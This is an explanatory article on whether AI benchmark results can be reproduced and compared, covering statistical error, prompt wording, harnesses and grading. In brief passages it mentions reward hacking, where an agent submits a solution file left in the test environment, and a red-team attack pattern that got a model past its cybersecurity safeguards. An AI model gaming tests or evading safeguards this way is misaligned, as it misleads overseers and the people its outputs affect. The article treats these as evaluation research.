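# Usability of AI evaluations: whether results can be reproduced, compared and acted on

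## What an AI evaluation is and who relies on its result

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system, run to support a claim about what it can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model. Government institutes, universities and private testing firms also run their own. The results appear in launch announcements, safety reports and the news, and they inform purchasing decisions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that testers can give many models the same test. Each question or task is called an item.

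Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the influence of benchmarks back to 1987, when a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA showed that leading AI did no better than simple statistical methods. That result helped cause a long slump in AI funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the deep-learning boom. Today people use benchmark scores to decide whether to release, regulate, restrict or buy a model. A score is fit for such decisions only if other people can reproduce it, if it can be fairly compared with other scores, and if it is relevant to the decision.

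### One score, step by step

In September 2026, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a long table of results, including a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, who tried to make the answers hard to look up. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right with free use of the web and more than half an hour on average, while people with or working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset holds the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

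An evaluation begins with the choice of items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), advises testers to decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they look for a benchmark that fits. A benchmark such as GPQA Diamond supplies the items ready-made.

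Next the tester sets up the harness (also called a scaffold): the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code through which the model attempts a task. For a multiple-choice test this is little more than a template of instructions around the question, but testers still build it differently. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares four public versions of GPQA Diamond and finds different wording in each. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, ranges from 0 to 1.0. Two of the versions come from OpenAI. One tells the model to think step by step and uses a temperature of 0.5, while the other omits that instruction and uses 1.0.

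The model then attempts the items, and each attempt at one item is called a trial. Because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, careful testers run several trials per item. They also set a budget, which limits the tokens (pieces of words), attempts, time or money the model may use. Many current models also have an effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists Astra at 96.3% on the xhigh setting and 96.1% on the max setting.

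A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides which answers are correct. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes a program that deletes the model's reasoning, looks for a closing line with the word "Answer" and a letter from A to D, and compares the letter with the key. Graders of this sort can miss an answer in an unexpected format. Epoch AI reports that the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, well below the score expected from guessing. The model probably often failed to give an answer in a form the grader could count, since a lack of scientific knowledge would not easily explain a score that low.

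The tester then combines the graded trials into one figure. Liquid AI, a model developer, samples each question five times and divides the number of correct answers by all 990 attempts. Another method counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

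The last step is the report, which for most readers is a number in a table. OpenAI gives them the following information about the 96.0%.

| Detail | What OpenAI states | Why a reader might want more |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6 Astra, in a research environment or through the interface for programmers | OpenAI notes that output in ChatGPT may differ slightly |
| Prompt | Nothing | Epoch AI found four wordings in four public versions |
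| Sampling settings | Nothing | Default temperatures in those versions range from 0 to 1.0 |
| Tools | Nothing for this entry | A model with web search might find the answers |
| Budget | The score is the maximum at any effort setting | OpenAI names neither the setting nor a token limit |
| Number of trials | Nothing | Liquid AI uses five per question |
| Grader | Nothing | A strict grader marks down badly formatted answers |

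Some of these gaps probably matter little here, as Artificial Analysis got almost the same score. The word "maximum" does matter, because a tester who runs several effort settings and keeps the best result will get a score raised slightly by luck. Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so 96.0% corresponds to 190 correct answers.

The model's name on a result can also be misleading, because another model may have produced some of the answers. Anthropic offers one of its models in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that can pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 on its set of benchmarks, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 at 92.6% on GPQA Diamond, while Anthropic reports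 94.1% for Mythos 5.

### Who uses the result, and for what

Developers ask whether a new model poses a danger that calls for stronger safeguards or a delayed release. In its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Outside testers contributed to the launch decision. A high score on GPQA Diamond would have added very little, because answering chemistry exam questions is very different from developing a weapon.

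Regulators want to know whether they need to intervene and whether they can rely on the developer's own assessment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

Buyers need to know whether a product will do their work and whether it is worth the price. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists procurement specialists, business decision-makers and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Suppose a government office wants a model to answer scientific enquiries. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 96.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3%, a difference of one or two questions. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, while Vals AI's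 *GPQA Diamond* (2026), another independent results page, lists Flash at $0.75. The benchmark gives the office almost no reason to pay more, and it doesn't show how either model would handle the office's own files. A company that screens job applications also has to decide which mistakes matter most to it, since a system that rarely misses a good candidate may also let through many weak ones.

Researchers use results to track progress, check whether a new method beats an old one and find out where models fail. GPQA Diamond is now of little use to them. Anthropic called it saturated in June 2026, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to separate them, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its main index in September for the same reason. Members of the public mostly want to know how good these systems are and which one to use, and a difference between the tested version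 and ChatGPT matters more to them than to other readers.

No single test setup suits all these people. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between claims about what a model can do at its best, claims that one model outperforms another, and claims that safeguards will hold. Testing a model at its best requires strong elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, and a claim about safeguards needs the strongest credible attack. The 96.0% score is a maximum, so it suits a claim about Astra at its best, but it appears in a row with the scores of five other models, where most readers will treat it as a comparison.

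### Reproducibility, comparability and validity

A result is reproducible if another party can run the same evaluation and get a result that agrees within the stated uncertainty. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond five times on its own setup and averaged the scores. This evens out chance variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't establish reproducibility, because a mistake in Anthropic's code would have affected all five runs alike. Only a separate team with a separate setup is likely to expose such a mistake, or a setting that nobody wrote down.

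Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs, and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch got 84.5%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 2.2 points. Seven of the eight published scores were first-party results, which come from the model's developer, while Epoch's are third-party results, which come from someone independent of the developer. Outsiders cannot always make such a comparison. Anthropic reports scores on long-document problems that exceed the length limit of its public interface, and says that customers cannot reproduce them there.

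Two scores are comparable if the difference between them reflects the systems and not the way someone tested them. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes a case where this fails. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that OpenAI had adapted. The difference between the second figure and a rival's score from the standard harness would largely reflect the harnesses. Changing the grader can also make scores incomparable. For DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, Anthropic had to replace the original grader, a Google model that is no longer available. Anthropic warns that the choice of grader can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems, so readers can compare its DRACO scores with one another but not with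 those in the original paper.

Validity is about the claim that someone draws from a score. The claim that Astra picks the right option on nearly all of these 198 questions is about its benchmark accuracy, which is its expected score on exactly those items. This claim is modest and well supported. A claim about graduate-level science questions in general is about generalized accuracy, which is the expected score on the wider population of items that the benchmark represents. The 198 multiple-choice questions support that claim less firmly. The claim that Astra is a better scientist than a PhD holder goes further still. Comparing Astra's 96% with the experts' 65% doesn't support it, because the experts' figure comes from the full benchmark, and Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers got right.

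A result can have some of these properties without the others, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, a developer trains a model on the 198 questions together with their answers. The model scores 99% in both the developer's laboratory and an outside one, so the result is reproducible. Both laboratories also test a second model with the same prompt, budget and grader, and it scores 80%. The 19-point gap is a real difference between the two models, so the scores are comparable. But the 99% is worthless as evidence of scientific reasoning, because the model has memorised the key. Testers call it contamination when test items or answers are in the training data, or within the model's reach during the test. In the second case, an insurer tests a model on a sample of its own confidential claims, with its own staff as graders. The result may be an excellent guide to how the model would do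 in that office, but nobody outside can reproduce it, and there may be no other score to compare it with.

### Kinds of evaluation

GPQA Diamond is an automated benchmark, so no person judges the individual answers. Such tests are cheap and easy to run on many models, but NIST cautions that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

In an agent task, the model works through many steps with tools, for example to repair a program or search the web. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 such tasks on a computer's command line. The harness and the budget matter much more in agent tasks than in a quiz, and there are more ways for a test to go wrong. For example, an agent may find a solution file that someone left in the test environment and submit it. Reward hacking is the term for getting a high score through a shortcut like this, which does not show the ability the tester wanted to measure.

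Human studies measure what people can do with a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The difference between their plans estimates how much the model adds, which a quiz can't measure. Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers the institute reviewed that had reported this kind of trial.

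In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, skilled people or programs try to get past a model's safeguards. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The outcome of such a test depends heavily on the attackers' skill and time, and a human trial needs new participants each time. But anyone with access to a model can rerun a 198-question benchmark in an afternoon. Most of the evidence on whether results hold up therefore comes from automated benchmarks and agent tasks.

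## How far a score moves when the same test is repeated

If a tester runs GPQA Diamond twice on the same model with the same prompt, harness, budget and grader, the two scores will usually differ a little because the model's answers vary between trials. Chance also enters through the choice of questions, since a different set of 198 science questions would have suited some models better and others worse. Changing the prompt or the harness moves scores too.

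### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the average is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the number of correct answers on n items has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of it is the standard error:

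SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 198 items, p(1 − p) is 0.16. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. With a reasonably large number of items, chance deviations follow a bell curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 5.6 points, or roughly 74% to 86%. Halving the interval takes four times as many items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

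These statistical methods are not new, but AI developers seldom used them. When Miller (2024) set out the formulas for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, developers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was one of the few that already included confidence intervals, and Miller concluded that some of those were probably too narrow and others too wide.

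The bell curve is a poor approximation on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that it works for benchmarks with thousands of items but usually gives error bars that are far too small when there are fewer than a few hundred. For example, if a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, the bell-curve formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score had no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 89% to 100% for the same result.

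### Variation between items and within items

The variance of 0.16 in the example has two parts. Some items are easy for the model and others are hard, and B stands for the variance of its success probability from one item to the next. On any one item the model may also succeed in some trials and fail in others, and W stands for the average variance of this kind. The two always add up to p(1 − p). If the tester runs K trials on every item and averages them, only the second part shrinks:

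- variance for generalized accuracy = B/n + W/(nK)
- variance for benchmark accuracy = W/(nK)

The second formula has no B/n term because benchmark accuracy is defined for a fixed set of items. The standard errors below, with 95% margins in brackets, are for B = 0.12, W = 0.04 and 198 items.

| Trials per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points (±5.6) | 1.4 points (±2.8) |
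| 10 | 2.5 points (±4.9) | 0.45 points (±0.9) |
| Unlimited | 2.5 points (±4.8) | 0 |

Ten trials per item take ten times as many model calls as one. They make the score on these 198 questions very precise, but they add little information about accuracy on science questions in general. Doubling the items to 396, with one trial each, would lower the standard error for generalized accuracy to 2.0 points with a fifth as many calls as the ten-trial run, but someone would have to write and check another 198 questions.

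Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured values of B and W close to these in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. About 80% of the problems were either solved in all five runs or failed in all five, so W was small. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy by only 14%, compared with 13% in the example above. The result depends on the setting, because the team used a temperature of 0.3, where answers vary less than at the higher temperatures common elsewhere, and few of its problems were of medium difficulty. Miller works through a case where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, so W is twice as large as B and repetition can remove up to two thirds of the variance.

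Pooling all the trials is a common mistake. Ten trials on each of 198 items make 1,980 answers, and putting n = 1,980 into the first formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points. That is much too small for generalized accuracy and twice the correct value for benchmark accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in both directions on their own data. They recommend running a pilot with two or three trials per item, which is enough to estimate B and W, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

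### Why a model's answers vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, does not eliminate W, because in practice the answers still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to the way computers add numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

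A language model's response to the same prompt can vary with how busy the server is. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and for speed its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and every token after that may change too. Many engineers had blamed the parallel processors inside a graphics chip, which may finish in an unpredictable order. The lab found that this ordering does not affect the results when a language model generates text, and that a chip repeats the same multiplication with identical results every time.

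To see how often this happens, the lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix slowed the server. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Testers who use a model through a company's public interface cannot apply this fix themselves.

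Perfectly repeatable answers would make a run easier to reproduce, but they would not make the score a better estimate of accuracy on other questions. If a model scores 80% and answers each item the same way every time, W is zero and B is the full 0.16. The standard error for generalized accuracy is still 2.8 points, and extra trials would not reduce it. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise for this reason, and because it can change the model's average score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. The total noise in the comparisons was about the same, but most of it came from the models' varying answers at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2.

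### Small mathematics tests

Researchers who develop reasoning methods often test them on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points out of 100. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. On AIME 2024, a single model's scores differed by up to 15 points. The paper gives the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but in its own ten-seed results the standard deviation is no more than about 9, so 15 is better read as the distance between high and low runs. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the standard deviation was usually under 2 points.

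Several published improvements were smaller than this noise. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% from extra training. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged scores over ten random seeds, the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, while the model they were built on scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR, built on the same model, reached 37.0% and also did better on other tests, so its gain was probably real.

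The team advises running at least ten seeds for tests of this size. That is sensible for comparing two models on the same 30 questions, but it doesn't make up for having only 30. The base model's standard deviation across seeds was 4.8 points, which gives a W of about 0.07 and a B of about 0.14. The standard error for generalized accuracy is then 8.3 points with one run and still 6.9 points with ten.

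Scores averaged over several attempts can also move more than readers might expect. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% for three seeds of a small Qwen model on HMMT, another mathematics competition, even though each score is an average of eight attempts per question. The same seeds differed less when averaged over four competitions (34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%), because high and low results partly cancelled out. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can give quite different impressions of a model.

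Agent tasks can be noisy as well. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents do business in a simulated marketplace and are scored on the money they end up with. Each model played ten times. Differences between models accounted for 65% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35%. A single game is therefore a rather weak basis for ranking two agents, and an average of ten is much better.

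### NIST's statistical model

In February 2026 NIST published a method for distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy (AI 800-3). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The method uses generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but used by few AI testers.

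In the simplest such model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of a number for the language model and a number for the item. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 1.39. They have no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added without producing probabilities above 100%. A language model at 1.39 has an 80% chance of correctly answering an item of average difficulty, whose number is 0. On an item 2 units harder, the sum is −0.61 and the chance falls to 35%. On an item 2 units easier, the chance rises to 97%.

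To draw conclusions about items outside the benchmark, the analyst treats the item numbers as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. The method is called "mixed" because it combines these random item effects with fixed effects for the language models. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. The analyst then converts the log-odds back into probabilities and averages them over the bell curve to get generalized accuracy. The averaging is necessary because equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. For example, 35% and 97% are about equally far from an average item's 80% in log-odds, but their mean is 66%.

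According to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's own summary, the new method gave almost the same scores on GPQA Diamond as simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It requires more assumptions, for instance about the distribution of difficulty, but analysts can check some of them against the data. The summary also shows that the usual formula, the spread of item scores divided by √n, gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

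NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The formulas above show how this can happen. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 84%, with ten trials per item and W = 0.04 for both. On these exact 198 items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a 4-point gap. For the wider population of questions, each score has a standard error of more than 2 points and the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the higher-scoring model may have been lucky in which questions were selected. A buyer who wants to know which model is better at science needs the calculation for the wider population.

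The method also separates variation between repeated trials of the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each question in the table task, but their scores varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore help more on the table task, while adding trials would help more on the argument task. NIST also used the method to estimate how hard each GPQA Diamond question was for the 22 models. Chemistry was the hardest subject, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates.

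### Items that belong together

All the formulas so far treat items as independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they ask several questions about one text, or vary one problem many times. A model that misunderstands the text may get every question about it wrong. Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, which adds the shared variation within each group to the ordinary formula. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error for one Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

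When test items come in groups, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent items, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. The correlation was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the variance grows about 7.7 times and the standard error 2.8 times. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

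Grouping does less harm when results within a group are only weakly correlated. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation within a project is only about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Clustered standard errors also become unreliable when there are very few groups, because the data then contain almost no information about how groups differ. Qiu found that with two projects, intervals based on resampling whole projects covered the true score only 53% of the time. Intervals that took the correlation from earlier models' published results covered it 94 to 95% of the time.

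### Is a gap of four points real?

Suppose model A answers 158 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and model B answers 166, with one trial each. The scores are about 80% and 84%. A reader who knows only these totals has to add the variances of the two scores, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points for the difference. The 95% interval runs from 3.5 points in favour of A to 11.6 points in favour of B, so the totals don't show which model is better.

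A paired comparison uses more of the evidence than a comparison of total scores. Both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose there are 24 of these, with B correct on 16 and A correct on 8. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 24 tosses give a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for B. If the models disagree on only 12 questions and B is correct on 10 of them, the probability falls to 4%, which passes the usual 5% threshold. The total scores are the same in both cases, with B ahead by 8, so telling the cases apart requires the results for each question, which launch announcements usually leave out.

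Wang measured paired differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. An 80% score on 198 items has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 4-point gap between two similar models is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. By Wang's shortcut, a real 4-point advantage on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, would reach statistical significance only about 29% of the time with one trial per question. Reaching the customary 80% power would require nearly 800 questions, or an advantage of about 8 points on the existing 198. A developer who finds "no significant difference" on GPQA Diamond has therefore not shown that two models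 are equally good.

Running more trials helps considerably more when comparing two models than when measuring a single score. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one trial to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The paper uses a variance of 1/9, but the correlation Miller assumes between the models gives 1/12, so the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.) Wang finds a similar effect on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. To be told apart, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points under an unpaired test with one answer per problem, 8 points under a paired test, and only 2 to 4 points under a paired test with many answers averaged.

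This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that repetition gains little, but much of the disagreement arises because the two results concern different quantities. For a single score, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, which repetition cannot reduce. A paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions, cancels much of that uncertainty and leaves the random variation in their answers, which repetition does reduce. Wang's data also come largely from higher temperatures, where answers vary more. In the 80% against 84% example, with W = 0.04 for each model, ten trials would reduce the paired standard error from 2.8 to 2.1 points. The 4-point gap would then be 1.9 standard errors, which is still just short of significance for a claim about science questions in general.

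Leaderboards give every model its own rank, even when the scores are too close to tell models apart. Zhou and colleagues used paired tests to compare each of their 16 models with the one directly below it, and could not tell the models apart in 12 of the 15 pairs. For all but one model, the 95% interval for its rank covered two to four places. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends reporting intervals for ranks rather than for scores. Rank intervals address what most readers want to know from a leaderboard, and they discourage people from judging a difference by whether two error bars overlap, which ignores the pairing.

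### How many human raters are enough

For questions such as whether a comment is offensive, the only answer key is people's opinions, and people disagree. Another group of raters might produce a different key, and a different model might then score highest. Researchers commonly collect one to five ratings per item and keep only the most popular label, so a comment that three out of five raters call toxic gets the same label as one that all five call toxic.

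Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how best to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator from real collections of ratings, including 107,620 social media comments and 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. The simulator creates two artificial models, one of which matches human raters slightly better, and checks how often a statistical test finds the better one. Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, both at Google, report in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, that one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable comparisons often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the tester divides them well.

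The best way to divide a fixed budget between items and raters depends on what the tester measures. If the score is the share of items on which a model agrees with the majority of raters, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. Testing whether a model reflects the whole range of opinion requires more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item made better use of a fixed budget than fewer.

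Other results favour rating more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings of the systems than rating half as many documents twice. Knowing the type of score helps reconcile the two sides, since a ranking based on average quality needs less detail about disagreement than a measure of the full range of opinion.

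The estimate of 1,000 ratings may also be too low for many studies, because the simulations treated ratings of different items as independent. In practice, one person rates many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. For agreement with the majority on the social media comments, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500, though it was still best to have one rater per comment. On the chatbot conversations, the same measure needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 people rating each conversation. A tester planning such a study therefore needs to run a pilot with the intended score and type of item, and to record who gave each rating.

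## How the test setup changes the score

Running more trials reduces the random variation in a score but not the effect of differences in setup. If one laboratory gives a model more tools or more time than another does, their average scores will still differ after a thousand trials each. In 2023, testers of language models worried mostly about the wording of the prompt. For today's agents, the harness, the budget and the computer the agent works on can each change a score by more than the gap between leading models.

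### Prompt wording and answer extraction

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five open models on the ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, using two common prompt styles. In the cloze style, the model sees only the question, and the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation. In the style of MMLU, an exam benchmark, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters.

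| Model | Cloze style | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

The margins of error are below 3 points, so chance cannot explain most of these differences. Falcon-7B falls to about the level of guessing when it has to pick a letter, although its cloze score shows that it can answer some of the science questions. It probably couldn't match the letters to the answers. Mistral-7B leads it by 10 points with cloze prompts and by 46 with lettered prompts. Developers did not always say which style they had used, so Biderman and colleagues had to infer from matching numbers that the published ARC scores for Mixtral and Llama 2 came from lettered prompts.

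Many benchmarks predate chat models, so their creators left no standard program for testing chat models, and later testers wrote their own. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Fourrier and colleagues of three programs for running MMLU. The programs gave widely different scores and ranked the models in different orders. Averaging the scores for MMLU's 57 subjects, instead of averaging over all questions, also changes the result by several points.

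Prompt wording has much less effect on current reasoning models in tests of this kind. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread is not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the same range as an effect of configuration, without this caveat. The experiment does not rule out a real effect of a few points.

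Extracting the answer from a model's response is difficult because people can express one answer in many ways, and the best automated tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are language models like those under test. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Multiple-choice questions avoid it by reducing the answer to a letter. In SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a second language model grades the answers. In tau-bench, a test of customer service, a second model plays the customer, so replacing that model changes the conversation. The below-chance score of Yi-34B-Chat and the shifting scores on DRACO show how large the effects of the test setup can be.

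### Sampling settings

Temperature seems to have little effect on a modern model's average score, and small effects are hard to detect in agent tasks because repeated runs differ so much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A 2-point improvement in a single run after a temperature change is therefore almost no evidence that the change helped.

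A limit on response length can lower a model's score. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it states its answer, and if the limit cuts it off, the grader finds no answer and marks the question wrong. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond. A tester who keeps a lower default will get a lower score for the same model, and will lose the most on questions that need the most reasoning.

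### The harness

Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. The standard error of a score on 500 tasks is about 2 points, so these effects are far too large to be due to chance. Their cause is hard to identify, though, because switching harnesses changes many things at once.

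The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without its reasoning it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

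OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves. Compaction summarises a long record so that the model can continue from the summary. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI does not give a separate score for each change. For comparison, it estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

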